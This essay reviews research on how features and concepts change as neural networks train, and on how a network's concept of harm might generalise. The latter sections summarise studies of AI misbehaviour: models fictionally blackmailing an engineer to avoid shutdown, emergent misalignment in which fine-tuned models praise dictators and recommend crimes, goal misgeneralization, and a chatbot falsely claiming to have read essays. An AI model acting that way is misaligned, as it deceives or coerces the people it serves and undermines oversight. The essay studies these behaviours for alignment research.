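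Simple features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that detect a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Most features were present in over 60% of the snapshots. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 snapshots were taken at or after that step.

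*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) found much more turnover than Ge and colleagues did. It trained a separate autoencoder for each of seven snapshots of two small Pythia models, and matched features by which tokens they responded to. In the smaller model, 43% of the features that responded most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end, but only 0.6% of the narrowest did. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. The crosscoder's shared dictionary favors linking features across time, whereas separately trained dictionaries may represent an unchanged feature differently and so make it seem to disappear.

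In the smaller model, Stecher and colleagues identified 51 long-lasting features, 37 of which were present by step 1,000. By the end, 64% of active features were linked to these 51, typically as narrower features that responded in some of the same contexts. This resembles the broad-to-fine progression that the linear theory predicts. Removing all 51 divided the probability that the model gave to the correct next token by about 2.5 on average, while removing 52 narrow features made almost no difference. Nearly all the damage came from removing 19 features that responded to things like garbled characters and word fragments. Removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, had no measurable effect, so the most durable features are not necessarily the network's most important concepts.

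What the long-lasting features responded to became stable early, but their directions kept changing. Putting their early directions back into the finished model worsened its predictions about as much as removing the features. A monitor built at step 1,000 to read one of these directions would therefore probably fail later, even if the feature still responded to the same words.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) seem to have found the opposite order, from specific to general. They followed the features that a Pythia model with a billion weights used to make verbs agree with their subjects. After a billion tokens of training, these included features for the word "woman" and for word endings such as "-ans". After 4 billion, they included a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. In the multilingual model BLOOM, shared features partly replaced those for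 single languages, though much less for Hindi and Arabic than for languages in Latin script.

The linear theory can accommodate this because it predicts that networks first learn the strongest pattern in the data, which need not be the most abstract one. For example, a common word ending may help more with prediction than a grammatical category does. Saxe and colleagues themselves describe data in which mid-level categories, such as birds, are stronger than the broader category of animals.

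Features can also lose their importance and regain it. In the Pythia model, a feature for "man" mattered for verb agreement after 1 billion tokens of training, hardly mattered after 4 billion, and mattered again after 286 billion. A study with only the snapshots at 1 billion and 4 billion might have concluded that the feature had disappeared.

### Splitting produced by the measuring tool

A larger dictionary often splits a single entry from a smaller one into several. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma language models. Recognising words beginning with L took two entries, while words beginning with N took only one. Splitting was more common when the autoencoder could use fewer entries at a time. The language model was the same throughout, so we can't infer from this kind of splitting whether it had learned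 a finer distinction.

In a related effect called absorption, a general entry fails to respond to some cases because a more specific one responds instead. For example, an entry for words beginning with L might not respond to "London" if the dictionary has a separate entry for that city. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Dictionaries that are too small instead merge features that the network keeps separate.

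Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added entries from larger dictionaries to a smaller one. Some improved it, so they captured something it had missed. Others could only replace existing entries that behaved similarly. Many entries in large dictionaries were also combinations of entries from smaller ones, so a feature that a dictionary finds is not necessarily one of the network's basic concepts.

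The same problem affects studies of training. Ge and colleagues found three dictionary entries that responded to repeated text, each during a different period of training. The model seems to have had a single feature whose responses shifted slightly, and the larger dictionaries split it into separate entries for different periods. This makes it look as if one feature disappeared and another replaced it. Across dictionaries of 6,144 to 98,304 entries, the larger ones had more of these repeated-text entries, but almost every snapshot after step 2,000 used just one of them.

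To show that a feature has really split, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. Jian and Manning have such evidence because they measured the model's predictions directly. It also helps to check what a feature does. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) found that preserving seven models' predictions took substantially less of the extracted activity than reconstructing their activations did, so much of what a dictionary describes may make little difference to a model's output.

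### What further training does to existing features

Developers usually fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on narrower data, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. Fine-tuning could reuse the model's existing features, change how much influence they have, or replace them. Many researchers suspect it mostly reuses them, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) says conclusive evidence is still missing.

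Crosscoders, the usual tool for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, may exaggerate how much the fine-tuned model reuses existing features. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a standard crosscoder can use only a limited number of entries at a time, and most of them go to features that both models share. It therefore rarely finds features specific to the fine-tuned model, even when small changes in activity have large effects on behaviour. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), which compared models before and after fine-tuning or deliberate unlearning, found signs that some original features were progressively weakened or removed. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate the directions of long-lasting features without changing what those features respond to, but they have not tested this.

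The effects are clearer in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence and often forgets the earlier ones. Masip and colleagues analysed how a feature changes when the network starts a new task. For a single feature, their equation reduces to

Δφ = −η(γσ − β)w

where η is the learning rate and w is the direction that the new task's output reads. The output's reliance on the feature is γ, the average square of the feature's activity is σ, and β measures how well the feature predicts the correct answer. If the new task never activates the feature, σ and β are both 0 and nothing changes. If γ and σ are both 1, the feature also stays the same when β is 1, because the output already uses it correctly. But if β is −1, the feature now points to the opposite answer, and each step moves its direction by −2ηw. Tasks that share features but use them differently therefore cause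 more forgetting than tasks with nothing in common.

The team then trained an image network on five tasks in sequence, each with two kinds of picture. In the layer they mainly studied, features important for earlier tasks still responded, but more weakly. To test whether accuracy on those tasks fell because the features had faded or because the network no longer read them correctly, the researchers built new outputs that read the features in their current directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others, which suggests that most of the loss came from fading. In two earlier layers, the features grew stronger. The experiment was small, and a version in which all tasks shared one output gave somewhat different results.

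### Enrichment or conceptual change?

When the linear network learns to tell birds from fish, every item keeps its place on the scale from animals to plants. Everything the network could already represent about animals still has an exact equivalent, so this is enrichment, like a child learning to tell poodles from collies. The same is true of GPT-2 when it learns how "sell" differs from other verbs of giving.

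A feature's direction can also turn without changing the concept. If the later layers turn with it, the result resembles a change of coordinates on one of Kuhn's maps. If they don't, the feature still responds to the same things but affects the output differently. Changes in how much a feature counts are harder to classify. A small change may be only a revised belief, but a large one could swap what is central and what is peripheral, as happens in children's concept of a baby. A feature that fades without being replaced is forgotten.

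Merging features is not always coalescence. A model might start with separate features for English and French verbs and later have one for both. This is probably more like learning that two words are synonyms than like Galileo's discovery that natural and violent motion are the same, unless the model had first treated the two kinds of verb as fundamentally different.

Differentiation in Carey's sense would require two features to replace one, without being subtypes of it. In the linear theory, this can happen only if the data change, because otherwise the data determine every distinction from the start. Suppose a network first sees blocks that are all the same size, and has to predict what each weighs and whether it sinks. The heavier blocks are also denser, so one feature is enough for both predictions. If the network then sees blocks of different sizes, it needs separate features for weight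 and density. This would count as differentiation if the old feature had driven both predictions, the new features split those predictions between them, and the network no longer used the old feature for anything. The tracking studies did not look for this combination. They also mostly followed features one at a time, whereas Kuhn and Carey both expect linked concepts to change together.

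## What does each account predict for a value-laden concept in a network?

A network trained only on blocks of one size doesn't need to distinguish weight from density, and an evaluation can fail to distinguish two things for the same reason. Suppose we train a network to disapprove of harm, using short stories labeled "wrong" or "fine". In every "wrong" story, someone intends damage and causes it. In every "fine" story, nobody intends damage and none occurs. We then give the network two stories from Cushman and colleagues' study of children. In one, Jack breaks a mirror by accident. In the other, Cliff tries to break a mirror and fails.

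The labels don't determine what the network should do with these stories. Let I be 1 if the character means harm and 0 if not, let O be 1 if harm results and 0 if not, and suppose the network's disapproval is

D = aI + bO

In the training stories, I and O are always equal, so any a and b that add up to 1 give every story the right label. Jack's story then gets a disapproval score equal to b, and Cliff's gets a score equal to a.

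Training still has to settle on some values for a and b. In the simplest case, a network with one layer of weights that start at zero, training divides the disapproval in proportion to the square of each property's strength in the input. If damage is twice as strong as intention, perhaps because the stories describe it in more detail, then b is 4/5 and a is 1/5, so Jack gets four times as much disapproval as Cliff. This result doesn't depend on any theory of concepts, so it can serve as a baseline.

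*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes two cases in which a concept splits. In the first, developers train an AI system to value transparency when that means explaining its reasoning clearly, but the system later becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. In the second, consent can split into explicit approval and approval free from manipulation once users trust an assistant that benefits from their trust. Spizzirri thinks retraining can't solve this, because people would express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, because people could already tell a clear explanation from an honest one. The old labels fit both, but people could label new cases to separate them.

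### Deriving the predictions

None of the philosophers and psychologists discussed so far made predictions about this example. The predictions below extend what they wrote about people and science, and they might not accept them. The predictions concern a network that keeps learning from text in which outcomes sometimes differ from what people intended, but nothing is called wrong. If the text included verdicts on accidents, the network could just learn those verdicts, and the accounts would be hard to tell apart.

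Kuhn's students agreed about the mass of every object until an anomaly showed which law each had used to learn the word. Suppose one network is trained on text saying that acts are wrong when people mean harm by them, and another on text saying that acts are wrong when they leave someone worse off. Both principles fit every training story. On Kuhn's account, the networks should diverge over Jack and Cliff, each applying the principle through which it learned the concept. Related concepts should shift together, so a network that stops classifying Jack's act as wrong should also stop predicting that he is to blame or needs an excuse. Kuhn's condition for trouble also seems to hold, because intended harms and actual harms overlap in the training stories but neither kind includes the other, as with the two kinds of planet.

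On a causal theory, what a network's concept refers to depends on what produced its training labels. Suppose the labels came either from people who attended to what each character meant to do, and who would have labelled Jack's story "fine", or from a program that looked for damage. If the stories and labels were the same in both cases, training would produce the same network, with the same verdict on Jack. Yet the verdict would be correct in one case and mistaken in the other, as with the two speakers who say "water" on Earth and Twin Earth. The causal theory alone therefore predicts which verdicts are errors, but not which verdicts the network will give.

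To predict behaviour, we have to add Boyd's idea that the use of a term and the property behind it come to match over time. If the source of the labels keeps correcting the network, the network's disapproval should come to follow whatever that source responds to, which may not be what anyone wanted. If the people who wrote the labels were harsher on poor characters, the network would partly be disapproving of poverty. Sinhababu argued similarly that a history of prejudice could make "right" refer to the wrong thing.

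On Kitcher's account, a word can refer in different ways on different occasions. The network has learned "wrong" from labelled stories and from general statements such as "it is wrong to hurt people", so its verdict on Jack should depend on which of these the context draws on. It might excuse him when the question resembles the training stories and condemn him when the question starts from a definition. Within each kind of context, its verdicts should be stable.

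The developmental accounts predict a sequence. At first, both intention and outcome should affect the verdict on a single story, and their balance should depend on what came just before, as the 5-year-olds' sorting depended on which blocks they had just held. Later, the network should judge wrongness by intention and separately judge deserved punishment, where outcomes still count. The judgment of wrongness should limit the punishment, so that the network recommends less punishment for Jack *because* it no longer classifies his act as wrong. The old verdict should return under cognitive load. A network can't be hurried in exactly the way a person can, but researchers could make it answer without writing out any reasoning, or give it a second task at the same time.

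This derivation is the least secure. It relies on studies finding that children come to base wrongness on intention, and no theory explains why the same shift should occur in a network. In a network trained mostly on insurance claims, the concept of wrongness might come to depend on outcomes instead.

If description and evaluation are inseparable in thick concepts, as McDowell thought, no purely descriptive concept should be able to replace the network's. Suppose researchers fit a second program to the network's verdicts, giving it only descriptions of each act, including what people intended and what broke. On McDowell's account, the program should match the network on familiar kinds of stories but go wrong on new kinds, such as one about a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap. Hare's account implies that the program could match the network on new kinds too. Elstein and Hurka's account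 implies that it would do so once it also received a rating of how good or bad the things at stake were.

| Account | Accident (Jack) | Failed attempt (Cliff) | Distinctive sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Disapproval grows with how prominent damage was in training | Disapproval grows with how prominent intention was | None beyond this |
| Kuhn | Wrong if the network learned the concept through outcomes | Wrong if it learned the concept through intentions | Blame, excuse and punishment shift together |
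| Causal theories | Comes to follow what produced the labels | The same | The source's real standard wins, even over a false description of it |
| Kitcher | Varies with context | Varies with context | Stable within each context |
| Developmental accounts | Mixed, then not wrong but still partly punishable | Mixed, then wrong | Wrongness limits punishment, and the old verdict returns under load |
| Inseparable thick concepts | No prediction | No prediction | A descriptive program fails on new kinds of case |

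### An experiment to tell them apart

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained one copy of a language model on texts about the first document and another copy on texts about the second, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

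The same method would work for harm, in four stages:

1. Train copies of a language model on texts that explain wrongness by intention, on texts that explain it by damage, or on neither.
2. Train every copy on the same labelled stories, in which intention and damage always coincide, and test it on stories like Jack's and Cliff's.
3. Continue training on text that separates intentions from outcomes but never mentions wrongness, blame or punishment. Repeat the tests at regular intervals.
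4. Have a judge correct each copy's verdicts, but only in stories about broken objects. For half the copies the judge goes by intention, and for the other half by damage. Then test all of them on stories about lost money or hurt feelings.

Three kinds of text and two judges make six versions, and researchers would have to train each version several times, because chance could also affect which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used a similar design with strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring the brackets to nest properly and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings such as ")(" obey only the second rule, so the researchers could tell which rule a network had learned if it rejected or accepted all of them. They also varied the order of the training data.

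The tests should measure judgments of wrongness and punishment separately. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), language models rated patients' responsibility for harmful behaviour much as people did but refused to act on those ratings when allocating medical care, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Models that did not reason before answering also attributed less responsibility on some questions. So if removing the reasoning changes the verdict on Jack, researchers need to check that it doesn't just make all verdicts milder.

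Some tests should avoid moral words, because a component that seems to represent wrongness may partly be responding to the word "wrong". For example, a test could ask the model to choose between two versions of a story. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 models for the internal components behind moral judgments. Its results held for judgments read from evaluative words, but only partly for choices between story versions. In one Llama model, those components accounted for 44% of the preference for the better version, compared with 15% in a control task.

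Researchers can also alter a network's internal signals directly, which they can't do with a child. Cushman and colleagues had to infer from statistics that judgments of naughtiness limit judgments of punishment. In a network, researchers could weaken the signal for wrongness and see whether the recommended punishment falls, then weaken the signal for punishment and see whether the judgment of wrongness changes. The developmental account predicts an effect only in the first case.

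The most informative copies are those whose texts and judge disagree. Suppose a copy has learned from its texts that wrongness depends on damage, and the judge then excuses people like Jack. Kuhn's account predicts that this copy will need more corrections than one whose texts agreed with the judge, and will tend to treat them as exceptions that apply only to broken objects. The causal account predicts that the copy will extend the judge's standard to lost money and hurt feelings, whatever its texts contained. Some results could support two accounts. A copy might follow its texts in most contexts, as Kuhn would expect, but reverse its verdict when a question begins with a definition, as Kitcher would expect.

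### Do a language model's words refer?

The causal prediction assumes that a network's "wrong" can refer to something. A model trained only on text has never encountered a cruel person or a broken mirror, and many researchers think its words therefore can't refer to them.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that a word needs very little in order to refer. If ants crossing some sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the pattern isn't about anyone. But if a student, Luke, sends the same sentence in a text message, he makes a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if that claim is all he has ever read about Peano and the proof was actually Kurt Gödel's. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man. The text used to train a language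 model has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that this settles whether a model's words refer, since a model may not belong to the community in the relevant way, or may need some minimal intention to use words as others do.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, answers that history alone can't fix reference. Kripke's account also needs speakers' intentions. Every sample of water people have named also contained oxygen, so the word's history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't settle this by itself, because chemists use "water" differently when they want a warm bath for a reaction and when they are studying isotopes, and something has to determine which use the rest of us defer to.

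The harm example has the same problem, because every story labelled "wrong" contained both a bad intention and a bad outcome. How the labellers would have labelled Jack's story could settle which of the two they meant. But then something must make the network's word take its meaning from the labellers rather than from all the other writers whose text the network has read.

The causal account may also apply only to certain words. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of it for names and natural-kind terms but ask what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. "Wrong" seems closer to "democracy" than to "Peano". So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about names, the causal prediction for "wrong" still depends on Boyd's disputed claim that moral words refer in the same way as "water".

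Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the whole idea. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that such intentions also fix the meaning of other words, and that models don't have them. Mandelkern and Linzen had already suggested resolving ambiguity by looking at a model's internal activity, which differs when it produces "kiwi" depending on whether the surrounding text is about the fruit or the bird. The same method could test Kitcher's prediction, by checking whether "wrong" has distinct internal representations in the contexts where the verdicts on Jack differ.

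Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that outputs can have their ordinary meaning without the model having any intentions or mind. In one of their examples, ChatGPT told a writer it had read "every word" of essays it had never opened. We can call that claim false only if the sentence meant something. Their argument is convincing for the public meaning of a sentence, but a network's behaviour depends on its internal workings. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, that inherited reference doesn't explain what internal organisation lets that reference guide a model's behaviour. A network's word "wrong" could refer to wrongness because ours does, even if its refusals and recommendations depend on damage instead.

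The predictions drawn from Kuhn and from developmental psychology depend less on this dispute because they are about how a network sorts cases and which of its judgments change together. Researchers can measure both without deciding whether the network's words refer.

### Does a network have anything like a theory?

Those predictions assume that the network's concepts support one another as the concepts of a theory do, so that a change in one carries over to its neighbours. The network need not be able to state the theory, since in Kuhn's account students learn "mass" almost without definitions.

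A network that computes only aI + bO fails this requirement. It has two numbers but no concept of blame or excuse for them to affect, so only the baseline applies to it. Whether a language model meets the requirement is an open question, but we could test it by teaching the model about an invented illness that makes people's arms jerk, in text that never mentions responsibility. If the model then excuses a patient who knocks over a vase, stops predicting that the patient will feel guilty, and recommends no punishment, its concepts are linked in roughly the way a theory requires. If only one of these judgments changes, diSessa's picture of many separate pieces fits better. In that case we could still expect mixed verdicts that depend on the situation, but not an orderly change from one concept to two.

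### Translating a goal from one model to another

In the harm example, the better model still contains everything the agent cared about, unlike in the coin-collecting robot's case. But it contains two things where the old model had a single harm, so the agent has to divide its disapproval between them. De Blanc's method for simple artificial agents gives a definite way to do this.

In his models the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent can't see the state directly, but it receives sensor readings that depend on it, and its actions change it. Suppose the agent has a utility function U, which gives each state of its old model a number for how desirable it is. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average

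U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o. To choose φ, a program also looks for a second map in the other direction. It adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. This means that translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

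De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, wants to stand on the rightmost one, and can only see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five squares. The best map the program found matched the two ends exactly and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares, so the agent still aims for the right end. If its goal had been the second square from the left, the new second square would have a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

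Applied to harm, the method would base its verdicts on what accidents and attempts look like and lead to. Suppose the old model has two states, *harm* with a utility of −1 and *no harm* with 0, and the agent mostly observes damage. An accident might map to *harm* with a probability of 0.8 and a failed attempt with 0.2, giving utilities of −0.8 and −0.2. The calculation doesn't include why anyone disapproved of harm. If they disapproved of malice, the translated goal is wrong about both Jack and Cliff.

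The method also assumes that a good approximate translation exists. De Blanc argues that both models resemble the same reality and so should resemble each other. Kuhn denied that this follows for the terms that a revolution replaces. For example, no category in Copernicus's astronomy corresponds to Ptolemy's "planet". The program would still return the best-fitting map, even if the fit were poor.

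De Blanc's figures point to a way an agent could detect the problem. If we translate a square of the new corridor into the old model and back, each end square comes back as itself, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time. A low figure marks a distinction that the old model lacked. An agent could treat it as a reason to ask someone what the goal was for, although de Blanc doesn't propose this.

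In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when a translation between two agents is guaranteed. The agents make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the separate observations have in common. Whatever variable the second agent uses, we can be sure of recovering the first agent's variable from it if and only if each observation alone is enough to reveal the first agent's variable. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which we can measure from any part of the gas.

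Suppose we split each story about harm into what happens before the act and what happens after it. In the training stories, we can tell from either half whether there was harm, so harm meets the condition, provided the halves have nothing else in common. Once accidents and attempts appear, the first half shows only the intention and the second only the outcome. If these make up one story in a hundred, and half of all stories involve bad intentions, the condition still holds approximately, with about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per story. But intention and outcome then meet it almost equally well, and they almost always match. The theorem therefore gives no reason to translate the old "harm" as one rather than the other, and the two translations differ only for people like Jack and Cliff.

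## What has been observed in networks, and which account fits best?

Two properties can coincide in a video game, as they can in stories about harm. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the network kept its skills in a new situation but used them for the wrong goal.

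### When the two properties come apart

In another game, the reward was always at a yellow line somewhere in a maze. The researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and the network went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The simple baseline predicts this if colour is more prominent than shape in the network's input, because training then gives colour more weight. The researchers did not measure prominence, so the result is only weak support for the baseline.

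A few training levels that separate the two properties can be enough to change the goal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network became much more likely to pursue the coin in later tests, even though running to the end would still have earned the reward in the other 98%. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was also enough. Location was harder to unlearn in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, and the network kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

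A causal theorist can say that the reward always depended on the coin, and that the network's goal became the coin once training separated it from the end of the level. This fits Boyd's idea, but almost any theory of learning from rewards would predict it too.

The harm example is harder, because the network keeps learning without further verdicts. *CoinRun* (2023) tested something similar with ACE, a purpose-built algorithm. Its agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information, and ended up pursuing the coin. Nothing in those levels showed whether the earlier rewards were for reaching the coin or the end of the level, so the preference for the coin presumably came from the algorithm's design.

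Parts of one network can also learn different goals, so a network could act on one standard and evaluate by another. Langosco and colleagues trained networks with an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which predicted the reward. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of the answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a wider set of 48.

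Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. This control is relevant to the harm example because the code was just as insecure and only the implied intention had changed. A network that had learned only from bad results should have reacted the same way to both versions.

Nadaf did not find this difference in the answers of the model Qwen2.5-14B. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Nadaf did find that the first training step moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the educational version, but this is much weaker evidence than a difference in behaviour. So sensitivity to intention may depend on the model.

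Researchers disagree about why such a narrow lesson spreads. On what Nadaf calls the inference account, bad examples are evidence about the kind of author the network is imitating, and a reckless author gives bad advice about everything. On the accumulation account, the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. The inference account predicts that a fixed amount of bad advice has more effect when it covers several topics, because this is better evidence of a reckless author. Nadaf found this when spreading the same amount of data over four topics. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another explanation, by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment limited to the training topic, and that it fits the training data better.

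### One shared feature or a related cluster?

Kuhn's account predicts that linked judgments will change together, so it matters whether narrow training changes a group of related features or strengthens a single one. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found evidence for a single powerful feature. It compared models before and after fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. Adjusting one of them, called a "toxic persona", was especially effective at making a model more or less misaligned. Further training on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated topic, could reverse the misalignment, which suggests that the earlier dispositions had survived.

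Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful training. The model read the same text after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activity overlapped across four topics, forming a small shared subspace, or set of directions. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the removal may have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread to other behaviour.

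Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that separately trained models shared much less once the format of the training data varied. They compared the directions associated with misalignment in these models, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Training one model separately on bad medical advice and bad financial advice gave directions with a similarity of 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code gave a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

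The spread of misalignment was also predictable from the original model's representations. Questions that the model represented as closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Kuhn's account could explain the effect of distance if the network represents related concepts close together, but it doesn't explain why the same bad advice should have less influence when it is written as code.

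The method of training matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, but when they adjusted all the weights, only 0.3% were. In another experiment, they trained on bad medical advice while steering the model away from the misaligned persona. The steering raised the misalignment rate from about 24% to about 50%, the opposite of what we would expect if a single feature controlled misalignment. This result may conflict with Nadaf's partly because Nadaf removed a whole subspace, while Drake and Eberstadt steered along one direction.

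Several studies find that many features change. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play strengthened, while those for refusal and empathetic language weakened. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three locations where activity from one misaligned model could partly replace activity from another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had changed.

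A partly shared cluster fits these results better than a single feature. It is less clear that the cluster consists of linked moral concepts, since sarcasm and role play belong more naturally to a character than to a theory of wrongness. Someone playing a villain can recommend a robbery and still believe that theft is wrong, and these studies scored how harmful the answers were, not whether the models still classified the recommended acts as wrong.

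*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* gives one reason a change in evaluation might spread. In all 14 models, largely the same components produced verdicts about morality, manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Removing ten of these components reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts in a separate set of scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random components. The models separately represented which kind of standard applied. When asked to name the standard, they gave the highest probability to the right one 81% to 92% of the time, but removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A change to the shared components could therefore alter many kinds of verdict at once, though the study did not examine emergent misalignment.

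This separation between evaluating and recognising the standard fits Hare's view of thick concepts better than McDowell's. It does not test McDowell's main claim, because the models only had to complete phrases with words such as "justified" or "wrong", and nobody tried to predict new uses of "cruel" from descriptions alone.

### Do reasons carry over better than examples?

The clearest evidence about how networks extend their values to new cases comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of further training.

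| Further training | Rate of misaligned actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and more ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own (3 million) | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is the most informative, because the model behaved well in both sets of examples, which differed mainly in how it explained itself. The advice examples were even less like the test, since a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice also did better in an audit. In another experiment, the team trained a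 model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Kuhn's account predicts that how a network learns a standard will affect how it handles new cases, and that it may treat corrections as exceptions for one kind of case. Both predictions fit these results. The causal account predicts that a standard learned from corrections will extend to other situations, so the audits are evidence against it, at least over one round of training. But explanations also contain more information than actions do. A model trained on an explanation of why blackmail is wrong learns something about other kinds of coercion, and we don't need Kuhn's account to explain that.

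The results seem to conflict with Kuhn's view that students learn terms like "mass" mostly from examples, though the students he describes also learn the laws that the examples illustrate. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that principles and demonstrations together seemed to work best.

The cheese experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues is a better test of Kuhn's prediction, because the two copies of the model ended up with different values even though only the reasons they had read differed. But preferences about cheese are much simpler than the concept of wrongness, and the texts more or less stated what else each copy should prefer.

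Other work makes the transfer look less reliable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction. They have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale and accept that the methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

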